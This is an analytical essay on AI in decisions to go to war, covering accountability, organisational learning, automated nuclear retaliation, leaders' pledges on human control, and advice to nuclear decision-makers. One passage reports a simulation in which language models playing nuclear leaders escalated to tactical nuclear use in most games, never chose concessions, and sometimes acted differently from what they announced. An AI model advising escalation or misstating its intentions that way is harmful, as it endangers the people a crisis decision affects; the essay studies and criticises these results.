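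Sarah Logan of the Australian National University writes about accountability after a decision to go to war. When officials in Western democracies deliberate about war, they produce minutes and other documents that investigators can later use to find out who is to blame. Logan expects AI to leave gaps in that record. As Erskine and Miller summarise her solution, investigators would borrow from the rules of evidence in international criminal law, which would let them apportion accountability without internal records or certainty about how the decision came about. Engineers would not have to make the software transparent. War crimes courts have experience of this because commanders seldom write down criminal orders, so judges often have to infer what commanders knew from their position and from what their forces did.

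The proposal would work no matter how opaque the software was. But few leaders ever face a body that can, like a court, compel witnesses and punish the guilty over a decision to go to war. AI could also improve the record, because a chatbot can store every question a minister asked and every answer it gave, which is more than most minutes contain. Governments could require officials to keep these logs without waiting for researchers to better explain how models work.

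Osonde Osoba, who studies AI governance, also argues that technical explanations will not solve the problem of accountability. Knowing which data produced an estimate doesn't explain why a president acted on it. He recommends a minimal set of governance standards to build a culture of accountability around the software, and regular exercises in which a team looks for weaknesses. He acknowledges that slow procedures could make a state take longer to decide and so weaken deterrence.

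Osoba is also less worried than most contributors about the loss of skill, which he regards as a result of useful specialisation. If software counts the tanks in satellite photographs, analysts will get worse at counting them but will have more time to consider why the tanks are there. This is persuasive as long as the software works. In a war, though, an enemy will try to disable or deceive it, and analysts may then need a skill they haven't practised for years. Armed forces could keep a few people in practice, at some expense.

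Bianca Baggiarini of Deakin University, another contributor, shares Osoba's doubts about technical transparency and also doubts that AI-supported decisions on war are compatible with democratic legitimacy at all. Miah Hammond-Errey, a contributor also at Deakin, argues that a state gives up some of its autonomy when its decisions on war depend on the companies that control the data, computing power and models. She recommends that Australia map these dependencies and build public alternatives where it needs them.

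### Effects on organisations

In 2024 Erskine and Miller expected AI to aggravate the faults organisations already have. The Erskine policy report of August 2025 allowed that AI might either degrade or enhance decision-making. In 2026 Erskine and Miller wrote of AI systems both enhancing and eroding what institutions can do, and included the changes institutions make to protect themselves. The new wording is fairer to contributors who see benefits, but it is also a weaker prediction, because almost any effect on an organisation would fit it.

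Erskine and Davis make the pessimistic case. In their account, a state learns when it examines what it did and then changes its rules and procedures. Their example is Britain's inquiry into the Iraq War, which Gordon Brown announced in 2009. The inquiry's report, published in 2016, concluded that the invasion had not been a last resort, and the government then reviewed how it makes decisions on national security.

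They expect decision-support software to obstruct this kind of learning in four ways:

- New routes for information would bypass established lines of command and review, at least for a time.
- Investigators would be unable to reconstruct the steps that the software had performed.
- Deference could become official procedure, for example if a ministry cut the time allowed for checking a program's forecasts.
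- Systems trained on past data would tie the state to what it had done before.

A state that had stopped learning would respond less to criticism from abroad, and so would be less likely to respect the limits on going to war.

The point about procedure is the most convincing because it does not assume that officials trust AI too readily. An official with ten minutes for a check that used to take a day will pass the forecast on even if he distrusts computers. The argument about past data is weaker, because officials also reason from precedent, and a ministry can replace a model faster than it can replace its senior staff. The Iraq example also shows how slowly states learn without AI, and Erskine and Davis do not claim that the British reforms will prevent another unlawful war.

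The Australian major general Mick Ryan is more hopeful. He thinks AI could help armed forces learn faster by connecting what small units discover with decisions at the top, but he expects success to depend almost entirely on people and their culture. In a regime like the North Korean one Miller describes, for example, the software would learn from false reports because officers hide their mistakes.

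In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) draw attention to "integrators", the people who fit a new system into an organisation. Engineers who did this job well made the aircraft carrier possible by getting ships and aeroplanes to work together. In the article's other two historical examples, good technology failed because nobody did the job well. In the Second World War, Japanese forces reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover the plan to attack Midway. In 2025, senior American officials discussed a coming operation in Yemen on the messaging app Signal. The app's encryption worked, but the officials accidentally included a journalist because one official's phone had stored the wrong number.

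Müller and colleagues point out that AI advice on war is harder to integrate than a code. Users of a code know what they want from it and can discover that it has failed, whereas leaders may want only "the right advice" and may never learn whether they got it. Müller and colleagues recommend training developers, integrators and users together, and deciding in advance who is accountable for a failure.

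Mitja Sienknecht of European University Viadrina has developed that last point. Software can influence a decision but cannot bear blame for it, and perhaps no single person controlled the result. Her conference abstract, *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), calls it ethically unacceptable that lethal violence could occur with nobody to blame. Under "proxy responsibility", designated people would answer for what the machine did. To make this possible, she proposes an AI oversight body within the military that would advise those deciding on war and include lawyers, ethicists, developers, integrators, decision-makers and members of civil society.

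This fits awkwardly with Erskine's view that advice from software leaves responsibility with the state's leaders. For decision support, Erskine's answer is simpler and better. A president who orders an invasion is responsible for it, whoever or whatever advised him, and an oversight body might let him shift the blame. Sienknecht's gap is more real in automated self-defence, where no leader chose the particular response. Even there, the state is answerable to other states for what its vehicles do, so the gap concerns blame among its own officials. An advisory body could do little in the seconds before a missile launch, but in peacetime it could ask whether anyone had tested the underwater vehicles against another navy's.

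## AI, nuclear escalation and strategic stability

Erskine and Miller think that fear of a future superintelligence distracts people from the dangers of existing AI. They believe existing AI adds to a threat to human survival only in the area of nuclear weapons, because a nuclear war could destroy modern civilisation and current systems could affect whether leaders start one. They quote the 1955 manifesto, the founding document of Pugwash, in which Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons put humanity's survival in doubt.

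In this argument, AI could help cause a nuclear war without being very capable or having aims of its own. A program that mistakes a harmless rocket for an attack could be enough, if a leader believes the warning and has only minutes to act. Erskine and Miller describe three routes to such a war. A state could let AI decide whether to launch, AI could advise the person who decides, or AI could make nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, which would give leaders new reasons to strike early.

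### Who decides to launch

A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could build a system that retaliates without them. An attacker could then no longer expect to prevent retaliation by killing those leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of simulated nuclear crises, Payne (2026) reports that experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

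The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, on most accounts, Perimeter would contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

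Several governments have promised never to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review requires a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States made a similar pledge that year at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

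Erskine and Miller's main reason for refusing is how much harm a mistake could do. Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, adds that leaders want to control escalation themselves and that armed forces want weapons that work. These reasons are probably more durable, because they apply even to a leader who cares little about the rest of the world.

Erskine and Miller overstate the result when they call it an international consensus. They describe pledges from four nuclear-armed states, the United States, Britain, France and China. They cite none from Russia, whose president spoke in 2018 of an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a huge nuclear warhead. The pledges also differ in scope. The American one covers information that reaches the president, while the Chinese account of the Biden–Xi agreement, which Lin (2025) quotes in *Artificial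 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, mentions only "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Shenzhen in November 2026. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), go further than the 2024 agreement because they also cover conventional attacks. But Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or define "major" or "involved", so an officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds could count as involved.

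Bessent gave this account in a CNBC interview. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The two governments had agreed on more practical steps in September. After a summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling incidents involving AI and faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. These plans also gave few details, but a working channel could be more useful than another pledge. If one side's underwater vehicle fired by mistake, its government could use the channel to say so before the other side responded.

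### Advice to the person who decides

A promise that a person will decide does not guarantee that the person will be well informed. Lin, a specialist in security and technology at Stanford University, imagines a fully automated process that uses satellite and radar data to produce a confident recommendation for a national leader. The state would keep its promise if the leader approved the recommendation, but the leader would have no other information with which to judge it, and automation bias would make approval more likely.

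Lin cites the American false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape was running on an operational warning computer. A realistic tape contains the same data that sensors would report in a real attack, so Lin thinks an AI system with access only to those data would almost certainly have reported an attack. Someone had to look beyond the data to find the mistake. Similarly, in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a computer's warning of American missiles as a malfunction. Horowitz fears that armed forces that trust AI will either remove officers like Petrov or leave them in place but less inclined to doubt the machine. Developers would also have to train an AI warning system largely on simulated attacks, because there are so few real ones.

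Erskine and Miller ask which human is in the loop. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike, so one person's temperament matters a great deal. They also doubt that any leader could understand or check an AI system's advice. This sets the standard too high, since presidents already rely on radar and few of them could explain how it works. A leader needs staff who can compare the system's output with evidence that the system did not produce, and who have enough time to do it.

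Their most original point is that there may be several loops. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, with a combined budget of more than $100 billion a year, and many treat the others as rivals. Each may build its own AI system and give the president a different answer. This resembles the divided government in Miller's 1984 account of arms control.

In a hypothetical example, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a conventional war, and one night State B moves its mobile missiles out of their bases. State A's air force uses a system that recognises launch preparations, which estimates an 80 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within the hour. State A's foreign intelligence agency uses a system that gives more weight to intercepted messages, which estimates a 15 per cent chance. An official with ten minutes to prepare a briefing writes that the chance is "about even",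 although neither system produced that figure.

State A's president asks why the estimates differ. Nobody knows, because the agencies have not shared their data and cannot trace how their models weighed the evidence. Then a junior officer mentions that State A's aircraft bombed a road beside the missile base that afternoon, so State B may have moved its missiles because it was afraid of losing them. The president now has a good reason to wait, but only because the officer happened to know about the bombing. If she had ordered a strike a minute earlier, there would have been a human in the loop, but one who did not know about the bombing.

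Agreement between the agencies could have been worse than conflicting advice, because the gap between 80 and 15 at least prompted a question. If both had used the same commercial model and given it the same images, they would probably have agreed, and the president might have mistaken a shared error for independent confirmation.

### Finding missiles and submarines

AI could also make nuclear war more likely without advising anyone. A country with a secure second-strike capability can afford to wait in a crisis. Erskine and Miller list several ways AI could weaken that security:

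- Constant surveillance and fast image analysis could reveal mobile missiles.
- Better ocean sensors could reveal submarines.
- Cyber attacks could stop a launch order from reaching the forces.
- More capable conventional weapons could threaten nuclear forces.

A leader might be tempted to exploit such an advantage, while a rival that feared the advantage might use its weapons before losing them. This reasoning resembles Miller's earlier writing on first strikes and on conventional attacks that hit nuclear command posts.

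Horowitz explains why a disarming strike would still be very hard. An attacker would have to find all of a country's mobile launchers at once, send their locations to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender tries to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly, and tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and on average two survive. Even if AI raised the chance for each launcher to 99 per cent, at least one would survive about 18 per cent of the time. Few leaders would accept those odds when failure could mean losing a city.

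The defender does not know how well the attacker can track its missiles, and it has reason to assume the worst. It might send them into the field early, allow local commanders to launch them, or plan to fire at the first warning of an attack. Erskine and Miller accept that AI is unlikely to make disarming strikes feasible in the foreseeable future, but they worry about the effects of this uncertainty. That focus makes their argument more plausible but harder to test, because nobody outside a government can observe how much its leaders trust their forces to survive a strike.

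Their decision to set aside future AI also works least well for this route, because the danger grows as the technology improves. Horowitz notes that if AI progresses faster than experts expect, the threat to second-strike forces would increase. He illustrates the experts' uncertainty with a 2017 survey in which AI researchers, on average, expected an algorithm to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. Within ten years of the survey, AI systems were proving long-open theorems. Better algorithms do not increase an underwater drone's battery capacity, so the oceans may stay opaque for a good while, but threat estimates made several years ago are probably too low.

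### Recognising an adversary's fear

The contributors to the Australian project disagree about whether AI would make a nuclear crisis worse. Erskine's policy report summarises three positions.

Benjamin Zala of Monash University emphasises the incentive to strike first. He thinks non-nuclear weapons such as precision missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons are already making deterrence more fragile, and that AI adds to the problem. But he also thinks software that detects unusual patterns could help a state find threats to its own forces, making it more confident that they would survive. He would have states use AI warnings to help their forces evade an attack, and limit other uses of those warnings. He also wants allies without nuclear weapons to assess their own AI, since their intelligence and conventional missiles can affect a nuclear crisis.

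Luba Zatsepina of Liverpool John Moores University is more pessimistic. Deterrence theory assumes that leaders who face destruction will be cautious. She argues that AI undermines this assumption by making decisions faster, harder to understand and subject to algorithmic bias, so rivals become more likely to misread each other. She also writes that competition over AI in nuclear command "can and will" lead to an arms race. That is too confident, because the states most satisfied with their present forces have little reason to join one. Her main remedy is constant oversight by human operators, which Erskine and Miller regard as necessary but insufficient.

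Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham and Marcus Holmes of William & Mary think AI could help leaders exercise "security dilemma sensibility". This means recognising that an adversary may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may have caused that fear. They apply the idea to the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials feared was cover for an attack. Software could search past and current data for signs of fear that analysts had missed. In the invented crisis above, it might have connected the bombed road with the missiles leaving their base.

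Wheeler and Holmes do not want AI to replace diplomacy, because they believe trust grows out of personal contact between leaders. Their proposal is attractive partly because a program only has to suggest an explanation, and people can then look for evidence. But an adversary preparing an attack would want to appear frightened, and could fool a system that looks for fear. Leaders would also have to want the explanation, since a president who thinks the other side understands only force can ignore a machine's suggestion as easily as a diplomat's.

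Zatsepina and the optimists are partly discussing different uses of AI. A system that requires a decision within two minutes would affect a crisis very differently from one that offers a second interpretation over two days, even if both ran on the same model.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Payne, who teaches at King's College London, tested how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

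On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that it was an accident.

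At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. The models went further in the following percentages of their games:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

The last column includes both deliberate and accidental all-out war. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign.

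No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Threats usually failed. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. In games without one, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects.

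The games are also relevant to Wheeler and Holmes's proposal. In one, Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate. In another, it described the dangerous spiral it was in and then ordered a large nuclear campaign, arguing that backing down would encourage every rival. A model can therefore identify an adversary's fear and still recommend escalation, so a leader might get a terrible plan even when the model's analysis is good.

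These results are weak evidence of how often real governments would use nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, and leaders have families, generals and voters to think about. The tournament had no human players for comparison. Its design may have encouraged aggression, since the games had winners, in some scenarios a model was told that its opportunity might not come again, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The models also commanded states, whereas Erskine and Miller mostly expect AI to advise the people who do.

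The study is more useful as a warning about how governments test such advisers. A ministry that tried GPT-5.2 in an open-ended exercise would have found it restrained, perhaps too restrained. In a real crisis, an official might type in the same facts and a deadline, and get very different advice.

### Which states would take the risk

Horowitz thinks AI could increase or reduce nuclear danger depending on when and where states adopt it. He expects trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. People first trust it too much, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. After some failures they trust it too little, and may ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

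The last stage may be hard to reach in nuclear warning. Real attacks are too rare to give officers much experience, and developers now replace their models so often that officers may barely learn how one behaves before the next arrives. Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the question.

Miller's stronger argument is that a state confident its second-strike forces would survive an attack has little reason to risk automating its warning or launch systems, whereas a state that fears losing those forces may accept an unreliable system because waiting seems worse. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to automate than the United States. Authoritarian rulers have a further motive, because automation would make them less dependent on people who might refuse orders out of disloyalty.

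Lin also argues that nobody can judge the risk of AI without knowing a country's forces and plans. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable, so a government may plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack, and a false warning could then start a war. If the same government relied only on submarines, it could use the same warning software but wait to see whether anything exploded.

He suggests several tests for whether a use of AI is relatively safe. The stakes should be low, people should have time to review the output, and there should be a clear way to tell whether it was right. It also helps if similar systems have been used commercially, if the rest of the system can work without the AI, and if a separate safeguard can limit the damage. Predicting which missile parts will soon fail does well on these tests, while telling a president whether an adversary intends to attack does badly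 on nearly all of them. AI could also strengthen human control, for example by helping to identify staff who should not have access to nuclear weapons.

Lin does not expect treaties to help much, because inspectors cannot see what a computer is doing without examining its code, and a state could easily disguise that. Horowitz is more hopeful about informal measures. He proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on naval encounters. It would rely on sharing information rather than inspecting software, so Lin's objection applies less to it.

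Horowitz's point about insecure states also implies that if American AI gets better at finding North Korean missiles, North Korea will have more reason to automate its own warning and launch systems. Even if the United States keeps a human in the loop for its systems, it could make North Korea more likely to remove humans from its own. None of the pledges between the United States and China deals with this, and a pledge that did would require the stronger side to give up a military advantage.
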